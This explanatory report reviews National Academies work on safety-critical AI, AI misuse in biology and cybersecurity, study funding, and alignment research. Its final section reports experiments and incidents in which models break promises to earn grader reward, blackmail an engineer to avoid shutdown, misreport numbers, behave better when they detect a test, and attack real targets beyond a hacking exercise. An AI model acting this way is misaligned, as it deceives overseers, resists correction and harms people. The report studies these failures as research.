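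The National Academies committee thought that such systems could be easier to explain and better at reasoning, but found that they worked mainly in simulations and struggled with new tasks and complex environments. Explicit rules also make the car's decisions easier to check but leave the problem of perception largely unsolved. Engineers can inspect a rule such as "stay two meters from anything that can move" and prove that the car follows it, but if the network mistakes the delivery robot for a box, the car will follow the rule and still pass too close.

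### Standards and public confidence

The National Academies committee wanted people to know the risks and benefits of safety-critical machine learning systems, but it did not ask for broad public trust in them. It wanted regulators to require better evidence, and it called for manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into wide use, instead of leaving investigators to study it after an accident. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration generally gets involved early in an aircraft system's development, while the road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end.

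This demand is hard to reconcile with Finding 3-7, since manufacturers cannot check some of the key assumptions before deployment. A reasonable compromise would be to release the car gradually, starting with a safety driver on a few streets and expanding the service as the rate of surprises fell. The safety case should state which assumptions remain untested.

The committee also wanted something like an institutional review board to examine plans for using machine learning in safety-critical systems. The 2022 committee on responsible computing had preferred using advisers to adding another central review. The difference is justified, because a car on a public road can injure people who never agreed to be in a test.

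Standards for safety-critical machine learning were still in development when the committee finished its work. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report published in early 2024, describes the difficulties of using AI in safety functions. A follow-up then in draft, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was to add requirements and ways to check them. The committee expected the follow-up to become a basis for later standards on cars, industrial machinery and process control. The committee also warned that general rules for AI need to fit with the detailed safety rules that each industry already has.

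The committee proposed a driving test in which a vehicle must show specific skills in different light and weather. A United Nations regulation already takes this approach for automatic lane keeping. Test tracks cannot reproduce every situation, so most testing would have to take place in simulation. Engineers would use the tracks to check that the simulation is realistic, for instance that its radar shows the same ghost objects that reflections cause on real radar. Experts would keep changing the scenarios so that companies could not design a car just to pass the test.

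An independent, publicly funded body would publish the results, as others do with crash-test ratings. Companies would have to report crashes and near misses caused by a system's perception errors, and upgrade vehicles already on the road once the cause was known. Near misses would be hard to count. If a car mistakes a delivery robot for a box but passes without touching it, the car's system will not detect the error and the company will not know there is anything to report.

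## Misuse risks: biosecurity in 2025 and cybersecurity in 2026

The Academies have examined the misuse of AI tools that do what their users want, as well as the danger from software that does not work well enough, such as a car that mistakes a delivery robot for a box. Better performance makes such failures less dangerous but can increase the danger from users who want to cause harm. Test results also help less with misuse, because they cannot show who will use a tool or why.

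The two publications that deal mainly with misuse are a March 2025 consensus report on biology and the June 2026 rapid expert consultation on cybersecurity. Kearney cites both in the September 2026 overview of the Academies' work on AI progress and safety, but does not mention the 2025 report on safety-critical machine learning. Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said in the overview that the Academies want to explore how AI can be "pursued and applied safely and for the benefit of all", but he announced no new study.

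### What the biosecurity committee concluded

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biotechnology. The result was the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, and Lynda Stuart of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design led the 12-member committee.

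The committee examined tools trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These tools are *dual-use* because the same abilities that might help someone design a harmful agent can also help others detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

People could misuse biology long before AI, so the committee tried to isolate what AI adds, which it called the capability uplift. It found the largest uplift in generating ideas and designs. Someone still has to build the design in a laboratory and test whether it works. If design takes ten weeks of a 100-week project, an AI tool that makes design ten times faster would shorten the project by only 9 percent.

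The National Academies committee then considered three kinds of misuse:

| Possible misuse | Could the tools of early 2025 do it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Design a toxin | Yes | Harm would probably be local, since a toxin does not spread like an infection |
| Make an existing pathogen more harmful | Only in part; they might model a few specific features | Too little data, and biology too complex to model well |
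| Design a completely new virus | No | No known dataset could train such a tool |

These judgments cover what the tools can do. For a full assessment of risk, the committee pointed to a framework from a 2018 Academies report, which also considers how usable a technology is as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker needs, and how well society could respond.

One committee member, writing in The Connected Ideas Project, called the truth about AI and biotechnology "neither so dire nor so utopian".

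### Data as a limit and a warning

Biological AI tools need large datasets to learn from, and good datasets are scarce. AlphaFold's developers could train it on about 200,000 protein structures because scientists had collected them in a standard public database. Outside protein structures and genetic sequences, biological data are mostly fragmented. The committee therefore regarded new datasets as an early sign of new abilities in these tools.

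The 2025 biosecurity report recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, adopt an "if-then" strategy. If a certain kind of dataset appears, they should test whether models trained on it gain a worrying ability. If a model has that ability, they should watch for attempts to misuse it. This avoids restricting research based on guesses about the future. But the strategy needs thresholds for action, which the committee left the agencies to set.

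The committee also wanted federal agencies to fund large, well-organized biological datasets and make them public, partly to speed up work on medicines. But if a lack of data is the main limit on dangerous tools, releasing some of those datasets could weaken that limit. The committee said only that a risk-benefit assessment "may be useful". It would have been more consistent to require one before an agency releases any dataset on the committee's own watch list.

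Companies that make genetic material to order can also help prevent misuse at the physical production stage by screening what customers request. The committee warned that some AI-designed toxins might get past current screening, and asked for research on better methods, including ones that use AI. Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, quotes Stuart as saying that agencies should "continuously assess and mitigate the risks" because AI is advancing so quickly.

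### The AI-designed viruses of 2025

About six months after the report came out, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that they had used AI to design complete, working bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*, these phages had the first viable genomes created with generative AI. The scientific information service CAS reports that the team made nearly 300 designs, of which 16 worked. A mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage, which a similar mixture of natural phages could not do.

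The experiment makes the committee's conclusion out of date if that conclusion was that AI could not design a working virus. It does not contradict the narrower claim that AI could not design one from nothing, because the researchers adapted their models to a well-studied phage and used it as a template. The phages also have very small genomes and do not infect people. The experiment does not show that AI can design a virus that could cause a pandemic, which was the committee's main concern.

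Its point about production has held up better. CAS considers making and testing the designs a bigger obstacle than computing, because as genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must try rises much faster than the computation needed for modeling. *From prompts to genomes*, an October 2026 article, accepts the phages as real progress but distinguishes between a genetic sequence that looks plausible and an organism that works. It also argues that unfamiliar designs need more safety assessment, because comparison with known organisms reveals less about them.

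One of the committee's triggers for a risk assessment was a model that could "predictably generate" a new virus able to reproduce. A 5 percent success rate is hardly predictable, but it is high enough for a laboratory that can test a few hundred designs. It is therefore sensible to treat the trigger as close to being met and do the assessment. The 2025 report is now best used as a checklist, since its account of what "available" tools can do is nearly two years old.

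### Why attackers may gain first

The cybersecurity consultation was written by Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Paul England, a consultant who previously worked at Microsoft Research. The Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund, a private gift, paid for it. It covers AI as a tool for attack, a tool for defense and a target. The Air Force committee had also studied AI as a target.

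Bliss and colleagues start from the old problem that a defender has to protect every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one that works. If a company has 1,000 possible entry points, each with a one in 1,000 chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. Few human attackers would have time to try all 1,000, but AI agents might. If better software made flaws ten times rarer, the chance would fall to less than 10 percent, which illustrates why they want security to improve across society.

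They also argue that AI speeds up attack more than defense. Software can largely take over finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and tricking an employee, but defenders have to coordinate across teams and avoid breaking systems that people depend on. Suppose an attacker and a defender each need ten days after discovering a flaw, and the defender spends the last nine testing the repair and scheduling its installation. If AI makes the attacker ten times faster but helps the defender only with the first day's work, the attacker finishes at least eight days earlier.

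The reverse is true in biology, where slow physical work holds back the attacker. AI also reduces the skill an attacker needs. Bliss said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026) that "you had to be a pretty sophisticated attacker to launch a sophisticated attack".

Limits on access to the best models, or on exports of AI hardware, could delay misuse, but Bliss and colleagues did not expect them to last because capable models that anyone can download are spreading worldwide. They compared the situation to the early internet, when companies connected computers faster than they learned to secure them. New features were easy to demonstrate and security was hard to measure, so security got less attention until major incidents led to reporting rules, cyber insurance and safer programming.

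The authors think defenders could gain the advantage in the long run. AI could continuously look for flaws, repair them and respond to intrusions, using an up-to-date picture of the whole network. Defenders have an inside view of their own systems that attackers usually lack. England called the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic", according to Galvin. This part of the argument is more speculative, because many organizations do not have a complete picture of their own networks, and an organization that cannot afford a security team now may not be able to afford automated defenses either.

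### Early evidence on attack and defense

Events in Britain have so far fitted the near-term forecast. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks partly to cheap, capable open models, which supports the doubts about access controls. However, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so ordinary precautions would still have helped.

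There are also signs of the defensive gains. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC says that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core software in one month. A fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated.

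GAO, Congress's auditor, took longer to reach similar conclusions. For *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, its staff reviewed research, interviewed officials and companies, and held a meeting of experts over several days. One of its cases, from February 2026, supports Bliss's point about skill. An attacker with little expertise used commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords and no second login check. GAO also agreed with the consultation that there are no widely accepted ways to evaluate what AI can do in attack or defense.

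GAO was more specific about possible responses, listing 16 policy options that it called a menu rather than recommendations. One is to give critical security functions a backup that follows strict rules and behaves predictably, unlike generative AI. Another is to require a person to authorize any important action an AI system starts. That would be hard to combine with the fast, continuous defense that Bliss and colleagues want, since an attack could succeed while the system waited for approval. The experiments on human-AI teams also give little reason to think a hurried approver would catch most mistakes. A reasonable compromise would be to let AI take steps that are easy to undo, such as disconnecting one laptop, but require approval before it shuts down a hospital's network.

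### The UK test of December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model completed its small, weakly defended network for the first time. The institute then built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the hardest, which has strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports how three OpenAI models did:

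| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 independent runs imply a success rate of at least 78 percent on this network, with 95 percent confidence. The models worked without human help and devised new techniques when existing tools failed. OpenAI had already rated both models' hacking ability as "Critical" on its own scale, and AISI found that the test supported this rating.

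The test is strong evidence that AI has made sophisticated attacks easier to carry out, but it does not measure the balance between attack and defense. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. On the other hand, many real networks contain old, neglected equipment that this one lacked, and the models might have done better with an expert guiding them.

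The result also supports the warning that AI is advancing faster than people can measure it. AISI spent five months building the network, and the new models solved it on their first attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### What the faster format gained and gave up

The biosecurity report came out more than 16 months after the executive order that called for it. The cybersecurity consultation came out about two months after the first model completed AISI's easier network, and five months before GAO's assessment. Officials could therefore use the consultation while still deciding how to respond.

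The shorter process involved fewer people:

| | Biosecurity report | Cybersecurity consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 12 committee members | 3 experts |
| Named outside contributors | 21 speakers and the author of a background paper | 5 experts, plus a discussion at an Academies forum |
| Reviewers | 9 | 5 |
| Recommendations | Yes, addressed to named agencies | None |

The biosecurity committee had 12 members, enough to include specialists in infectious disease, computing and ethics. Bliss and colleagues sought outside advice and went through independent review, but someone from another field was less likely to challenge a shared assumption than on the biosecurity committee.

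The consultation's lack of recommendations is probably the greater loss. The biosecurity committee could recommend that two agencies monitor new datasets and models, so Congress can ask them whether they did. The consultation could describe the need for better measurement but could not formally recommend that any agency provide it.

The faster publication has proved accurate so far, but its main forecasts are broad and only a few months old. The biosecurity committee made a more specific claim, so the phage experiment could make part of it outdated. Since the Academies do not revise finished reports, a rapid consultation would be a good way to reassess that claim without waiting for another full study.

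## Who paid for the studies and what their scope left out

A new review of the biosecurity committee's claims would need a sponsor, and sponsors help word the question a committee must answer. Federal agencies paid for most of the Academies' main publications on AI, and three of the consensus reports were for the military. A report's front matter lists the sponsor and sometimes the contract, but not how much the study cost. The only amount in the table comes from the funder's website.

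| Year | Publication | Type | Sponsor | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* | Special publication | Unconfirmed | Health care |
| 2021 | *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* | Workshop proceedings | NIST | No consensus findings |
| 2022 | *Human-AI Teaming* | Consensus report | Air Force Research Laboratory | Research gaps and priorities |
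| 2022 | *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* | Consensus report | National Science Foundation | No recommendations on regulation |
| 2023 | *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* | Consensus report | Department of the Air Force | Air Force testing |
| 2024 | "Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI" | Opinion article | An academy endowment, for the authors' retreat | AI in scientific research |
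| 2025 | *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* | Workshop proceedings | NIST | No consensus findings |
| 2025 | *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* | Consensus report | Defense Department | What AI tools can do, rather than a full assessment of risk |
| 2025 | *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* | Special publication | Three foundations and the National Institutes of Health | Health and medicine |
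| 2025 | *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* | Consensus report | Open Philanthropy, $309,441 | No recommendations; excludes wider AI safety, the human role and cybersecurity |
| 2026 | *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* | Rapid expert consultation | A private family gift | No policy recommendations |

### From advanced AI to cars and power grids

Of the studies, the 2025 report on safety-critical machine learning matches its funder's interests least. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI, recommended the grant for the report in 2022 under its program on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

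The study's question was narrower than the program from the start, because the grant was for research on machine learning in "safety-critical environments". But the National Academies' project description, *Using Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Applications*, especially emphasized "very large or complex models". The committee was to consider how to test systems that use machine learning, how to meet reliability requirements with a model whose workings nobody can see, and how monitoring could help human operators prevent accidents. It could offer findings and conclusions but no recommendations.

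In the report's preface, the National Academies committee called the role of people "an important dimension to safety" but left it to other studies, along with cybersecurity. The committee did examine deliberate attempts to fool a model. It did not focus on chatbots, the best-known products of very large models.

In Box S-1 of the summary, which deals with the broader public debate about AI safety, the National Academies committee limited "safety" to physical harm and listed wider concerns that it would not cover, including trustworthiness, privacy, fairness and economic inequality. It added that this "does not in any way imply" that those concerns do not deserve "urgent and serious consideration", which is weaker than saying that they do.

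Trustworthiness is a surprising item on the list because the project description had made it the subject of the study. The committee probably meant the word in its broad public sense, since it did study reliability and testing. A surprising omission is that people could lose control of a highly capable system, a concern central to the funder's program.

Limiting the scope to physical harm is reasonable. Safety engineers already have definitions, standards and accident data for it, and a committee of ten could not have covered every harm people associate with AI. Leaving out the human role is harder to defend, because an operator who trusts a system too much can undo the safeguards engineers have built into it, and the project description specifically mentioned operators.

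### Contracts with the military

The 2022 teaming report was funded through the National Academies' contract with the Wright Brothers Institute, a subcontract to the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to its front matter. The board responsible for the study also had general grants from NASA, the Army Research Laboratory and two professional societies. The committee's full name included the Air Force laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing. In the preface, the committee's chair, Mica Endsley, thanked the Air Force laboratory for its "partnership" and hoped it would find the research topics useful.

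Such closeness is normal when a laboratory wants to know which research to fund. The researchers' own interest in the answer deserves more attention. One of the two societies, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, represents people who would do much of the proposed work, and several committee members came from the same field. The committee produced 57 research objectives. The list may be right, but researchers asked to find gaps in their own field are unlikely to report only a few.

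The Department of the Air Force funded the 2023 testing report through a direct contract. The National Academies committee told the service that it could not test AI as rigorously as it tests aircraft, a finding that was probably unwelcome to its leaders. But one of the two organizations that requested the study was a test wing, and the committee's call for more investment, staff and authority for testing would help such units argue for a larger budget. The committee included a co-chair from NVIDIA, a member from Intel and, until December 2022, one from the weapons maker Raytheon.

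### Who funded and who wrote the health code

The National Academy of Medicine credits the National Institutes of Health and three charitable foundations with funding its 2025 health AI code, and lists no companies as funders. The foundations are the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and the California Health Care Foundation.

Five of the 21 authors worked for Microsoft, Google, Philips or UnitedHealth Group, and two of the group's three leaders were from Google and Philips. The working groups included people from the drug maker Pfizer and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Authors, editors and other contributors had to declare their business ties and financial interests, as well as relevant interests of relatives and close associates. The book summarizes these declarations.

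Companies helped write a code for their own health AI products, and the code is voluntary and sets no minimum performance. We would expect this if commercial interests had weakened the code, but there was also a good reason to avoid a universal threshold, since health AI has so many different uses. We can't tell from the text alone whether commercial interests or the variety of uses mattered more.

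### Safeguards and their critics

Consensus committees work under stricter rules on conflicts of interest, balance and outside review. For example, the National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) has an appendix for disclosing conflicts that the institution considered unavoidable. Several of its 16 committee members had worked in the fossil fuel industry, according to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*.

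The most serious recent attacks on these safeguards concern climate science, but the same institution produced the AI studies under much the same procedures. The main dispute is over a climate chapter in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for judges that also covers AI. The Academies produce it with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts.

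In January 2026, Republican state attorneys general accused the chapter's two authors of siding with lawsuits against oil companies. AEI's *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges* adds that the chapter reused parts of their earlier publications. According to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual*, the authors replied that scientists and judges had reviewed the chapter to the same standards as the others.

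The judicial center removed the chapter, but the Academies at first refused to take it off their own website. In May, 11 Republican members of Congress wrote to ask the White House to investigate and accused the Academies of "ideological capture" (Office of Rep. Burlison, *Letter to Secretary Duffy and Director Vought*). In July, President Trump ordered officials to consider suspending or debarring the Academies from federal funding (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*).

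The Academies took the chapter down in August and announced a review of how they had produced it, according to Clark's *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (2026). They said in *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* that they had an obligation to examine such questions honestly, but that the review was "not about the validity of climate science". The dispute over debarment was still open in late September, according to Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026).

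Private sponsors have drawn criticism too. Republicans on the House Science Committee objected that a committee studying the causes of extreme weather had received money from the Bezos Earth Fund and the Heising-Simons Foundation, which they said had "progressive environmental leanings". They also demanded the Academies' correspondence with donors. Drew Shindell of Duke University, who contributed to an Academies climate report, replied in Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution* that the panel had included people from industry and that nobody had disagreed about the overall conclusions.

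It is fairer to judge a study by whether its sponsor changed the committee's conclusions than by the sponsor's known views. If a foundation's views were enough to discredit a study, the objection would apply equally to the safety-critical report, which Open Philanthropy funded.

### Influence on the question and on the answer

Sponsors clearly influence the questions that committees study, since no statement of task goes ahead without their agreement. For example, the committee on responsible computing could not recommend regulation, and the Air Force committee examined the Air Force's own test capabilities. The safety-critical committee had to say what investments in research "are needed", wording that implies some are.

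Sponsors also affect which questions the studies leave out. None of the publications in the table is mainly about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The sponsors are not solely responsible for this gap, because the Academies could have paid for such a study themselves, as they are paying for their new committee on AI in science.

The evidence that funders influenced the studies' conclusions is much weaker. The Air Force paid for a report that found serious faults in the Air Force's own testing. Open Philanthropy paid for one that set aside the foundation's main concern, which suggests that it did not direct the committee's work. But the committee concluded that machine learning falls short of safety standards and needs more research, which would suit a funder worried about AI, so the case does not rule out influence.

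Each report carries a notice that its conclusions do not necessarily reflect the sponsor's views, which is little evidence for or against sponsor influence. Outsiders cannot check how a draft changed, because the Academies keep drafts and reviewers' comments confidential. Releasing both after, say, five years would let researchers look for signs of influence while still protecting the committee during its work.

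The most direct evidence of outside pressure on a committee involves critics rather than sponsors. Zhang reported that in January 2025 the Academies removed a member of the extreme weather committee on the same day that an oil industry blog criticized her for saying that such research had a role in litigation. Another member resigned because she feared attacks from conservative groups and the Trump administration. These departures changed who wrote the findings, but they don't show that the findings changed.

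### Lost contracts and a smaller staff

Debarment would be a severe blow. Federal money made up nearly half of the Academies' revenue in 2024, according to Zhang (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Suggest Cutting Off Funding for National Academies*. The National Research Council, which runs most of the studies, had already lost more than 50 federal contracts by late 2025 and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, gives the changes in its spending:

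| National Research Council spending | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Total | Down 8 percent, from $205 million to $189 million |
| Direct work, such as committee meetings and staff pay | Down 14 percent |
| Money passed on to others, such as grants and fellowships | Up 12 percent |
| Funds from the National Science Foundation | Down 27 percent |
| Funds from NASA | Down 20 percent |
| Funds from the Department of Energy | Up 10 percent |

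The total understates the effect on studies. If it consists only of direct work and money passed on to others, spending on direct work fell by roughly $22 million, while the money passed on rose by about $6 million. A spokesperson for the Academies cautioned that annual spending does not measure canceled or new awards, because one award often pays for several years of work. The full effect of the lost contracts may therefore not show up until later.

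The Academies had deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023, before the Trump administration's cuts, according to Wadman (2025) in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*. In June 2025 the National Academies (2025) announced that most of the work of five program divisions would move into two centers with six program areas each. They said the plan followed a yearlong analysis and would make them more nimble, and acknowledged that federal policies and budgets were changing rapidly. Mervis (2025) reported in *U.S. National Academies adopts new business model to weather a financial storm* that up to a fifth of the advisory boards could disappear. Higher membership dues, more donations and a hiring freeze helped produce a surplus of $3.6 million in 2025.

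These figures do not separate AI from other subjects. The fall in National Science Foundation money is probably the most worrying for AI work, because that agency requested both the responsible computing report and the April 2026 meeting on AI security. Private gifts and the Academies' own funds can replace some of it, as they have for the cybersecurity consultation and the committee on AI in science. But studies paid for this way lack the safeguards of the 1997 law.

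Randy Schekman, who chaired the 2026 report on correcting the scientific record, told Zhang that the cutbacks, including staff shortages, had affected even activities funded largely by philanthropy.

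## Academy concepts of assurance compared with alignment research

The 2025 committee on safety-critical machine learning left out the danger that people could lose control of a highly capable system. Alignment researchers, many of whom work for the companies that build such systems, study this danger directly. A safety engineer starts with a requirement, such as "never delete the server's logs", and asks how often the system breaks it. An alignment researcher also asks why the system follows the requirement, and whether it would still do so if nobody were checking.

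Suppose two AI agents manage a company's servers, and both leave the logs intact in 1,000 tests. The first has learned that the company wants to keep its logs, while the second has learned that its score drops when logs disappear. Both have a measured failure rate of zero, but the company can rely only on the first when the agents aren't being scored.

Most of the committee's concepts have a counterpart in alignment research:

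| Safety engineering | Alignment research | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation: a classifier uses snow to recognize bears | Reward-seeking: a model does whatever it thinks will earn a high score | More varied training data may not fix it |
| Calibration: a car's stated confidence matches its accuracy | Honesty: a model admits what it does not know | The model may score better by misreporting |
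| Operational domain: a car built for dry roads meets snow | Generalization of values: a model trained to be honest in conversation gets control of a company's email | Nobody can list the conditions in advance |
| Traceability: engineers trace an error to its cause | Interpretability: researchers look for a model's reasons in its internal activity | Explanations of large models are partial |
| Safety case for a machine | Safety case for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models | The argument must also deal with hidden goals |

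### Snow, bears and graders

Developers train many language models partly by reinforcement learning. A program called a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The model may learn to do the task as intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The model's behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

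Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. The team, from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, with about 300 attempts per condition:

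| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The researchers ran a similar experiment on harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at learning from documents.

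These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released model behaves, but they suggest that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking as a side effect. Training a model to cheat has a stronger effect. In gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, it raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The experiment resembles the committee's check for shortcuts, but the researchers changed the model's belief about the grader instead of the background of a picture. They could not just put that belief in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test, as gpt-5.5 did in one of their examples. The equivalent of adding pictures of bears on grass, the usual fix for the snow problem, may also fail. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score as well on the new examples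 as a model with the intended goal, so training will not correct it.

### Confidence and guessing

In one example from the National Academies committee, a car predicts with 99 percent confidence that a pedestrian's next position will fall within a set of possible places. Developers can check that confidence against where pedestrians actually go. The committee noted that calibration takes comparatively little data, provided the data resemble the conditions in which the system is used.

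The way people grade a language model's answers can make the model poorly calibrated. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or blank one, a model with a 20 percent chance of guessing right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by leaving the answer blank. Training on such a test therefore teaches the model to guess. If the test also deducts one point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 50 percent sure. Better scoring can therefore solve much of the problem when the grader knows the right answer.

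Calibration helps less when a model misreports something the grader is unlikely to check. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. The model sometimes reported slightly different numbers from those its code used, and the difference mattered. Calibration would not have caught this, because the right numbers were in the code and there was nothing to be uncertain about.

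### Values outside the training conditions

A self-driving car designed for freeways in daylight can be programmed not to drive when it detects fog. Developers can't set similar limits for a general-purpose model, because people use it for everything from recipes to running servers. They have to hope that the values they train in some situations carry over to the rest.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training improve behavior beyond the training cases. They tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Training on similar cases improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well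 also helped, as did training on documents about the written principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

Anthropic's shorter post on the work, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), reports that training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ethical advice improved behavior as much as training on 84 million tokens of cases like the test. According to an excerpt from the post, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs of this test, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

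An engineer would recognize the first result as teaching to the test. The second is more encouraging because giving advice is very different from being threatened with shutdown, but a perfect score on one well-known test is limited evidence about other situations. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also works at Anthropic, so the company's own researchers do not regard the problem as solved.

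Developers can't safely test an AI system in the situations that matter most, where it could succeed if it went rogue. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls these situations "dangerous inputs". Developers therefore have to rely on the system's behavior in safe situations.

### When a model notices the test

Testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. An object classifier may violate that assumption when it encounters fog that was absent from its tests, but it cannot detect that it is being tested. A language model may detect a test from clues, such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient password, and behave differently as a result.

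Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. If testers ran 300 trials of such a model and saw no bad behavior, they could normally put an upper bound of 1 percent on how often it misbehaves. But if the model suspected a test in 96 percent of those trials, only 12 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 12 clean trials support an upper bound of only about 22 percent. The testers would need to run 7,500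 trials to get 300 in which the model suspected nothing.

This is the worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. If suspicion has no effect, all 300 trials count. Testers therefore need to measure both how common suspicion is and how it affects behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 for measuring only how common it is. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models, but gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

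In a small experiment, peralice measured the effect directly by adding one line to a prompt, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice called the work very tentative. Even so, anyone who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line in the prompt would have found about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it.

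A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 the UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute then recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The investigators found similar behavior in other companies' models. They advise testers to count bad behavior as evidence of an alignment failure even when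 the model believed nobody real was involved.

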